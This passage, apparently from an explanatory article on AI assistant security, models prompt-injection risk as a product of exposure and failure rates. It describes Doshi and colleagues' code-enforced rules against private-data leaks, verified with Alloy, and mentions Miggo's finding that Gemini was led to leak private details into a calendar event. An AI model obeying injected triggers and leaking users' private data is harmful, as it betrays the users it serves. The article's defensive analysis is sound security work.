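harmful events = n × t × p × s

Here n is the number of items the assistant reads, t is the share that contain a trigger, p is the chance that a trigger misleads the model, and s is the chance that the safeguards then fail to prevent the harm. An analysis based on exposure relies on t being small, but an attacker can send an item that is certain to contain a trigger. Better training lowers p, though attackers can keep trying. A rule in ordinary code can reduce s to zero for the actions it covers. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review of how such agents fail, likewise finds that formal limits on actions hold regardless of the model's reasoning, though they make the agent somewhat less flexible.

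Doshi and colleagues checked their design with Alloy, a program that searches a formal model of a design for sequences of steps that break a rule. Alloy quickly found sequences in which private data leaked by email when the safeguards were absent, but found none once they were added. The assistant could still reschedule a meeting and notify everyone with the safeguards in place. The search covered sequences only up to a limited length, and the team had not yet built the software that would enforce the rules on a working assistant.

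The rules also depend on correct labels, because the software uses them to identify private details. Doshi and colleagues would require every tool to label the data it returns as private or public, with "unsure" as an option for personal information. A company can probably trust labels from its own tools, but labels from an outside supplier's tools would need certification or some other check.

A rule blocks only the routes its writers thought of. Blocking private details in emails would not have stopped the leak that Miggo found in Gemini, where the details went into a new calendar event. Starting from the loss helps because analysts then have to ask about every way private details could leak, not just the one in the latest attack. Doshi's assistant can't create events, which removes that route.

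Stricter rules can stop the assistant from doing its job. Doshi and colleagues mention the option of forbidding any email once the assistant has listed the user's events. That would keep the medical appointment private, but it would also seem to prevent the assistant from telling coworkers that their meeting had moved. A less drastic option is to hide unrelated events from the model before it writes the email. For high-stakes work, Doshi and colleagues accept that the right answer may be an agent with very little autonomy, or no agent.
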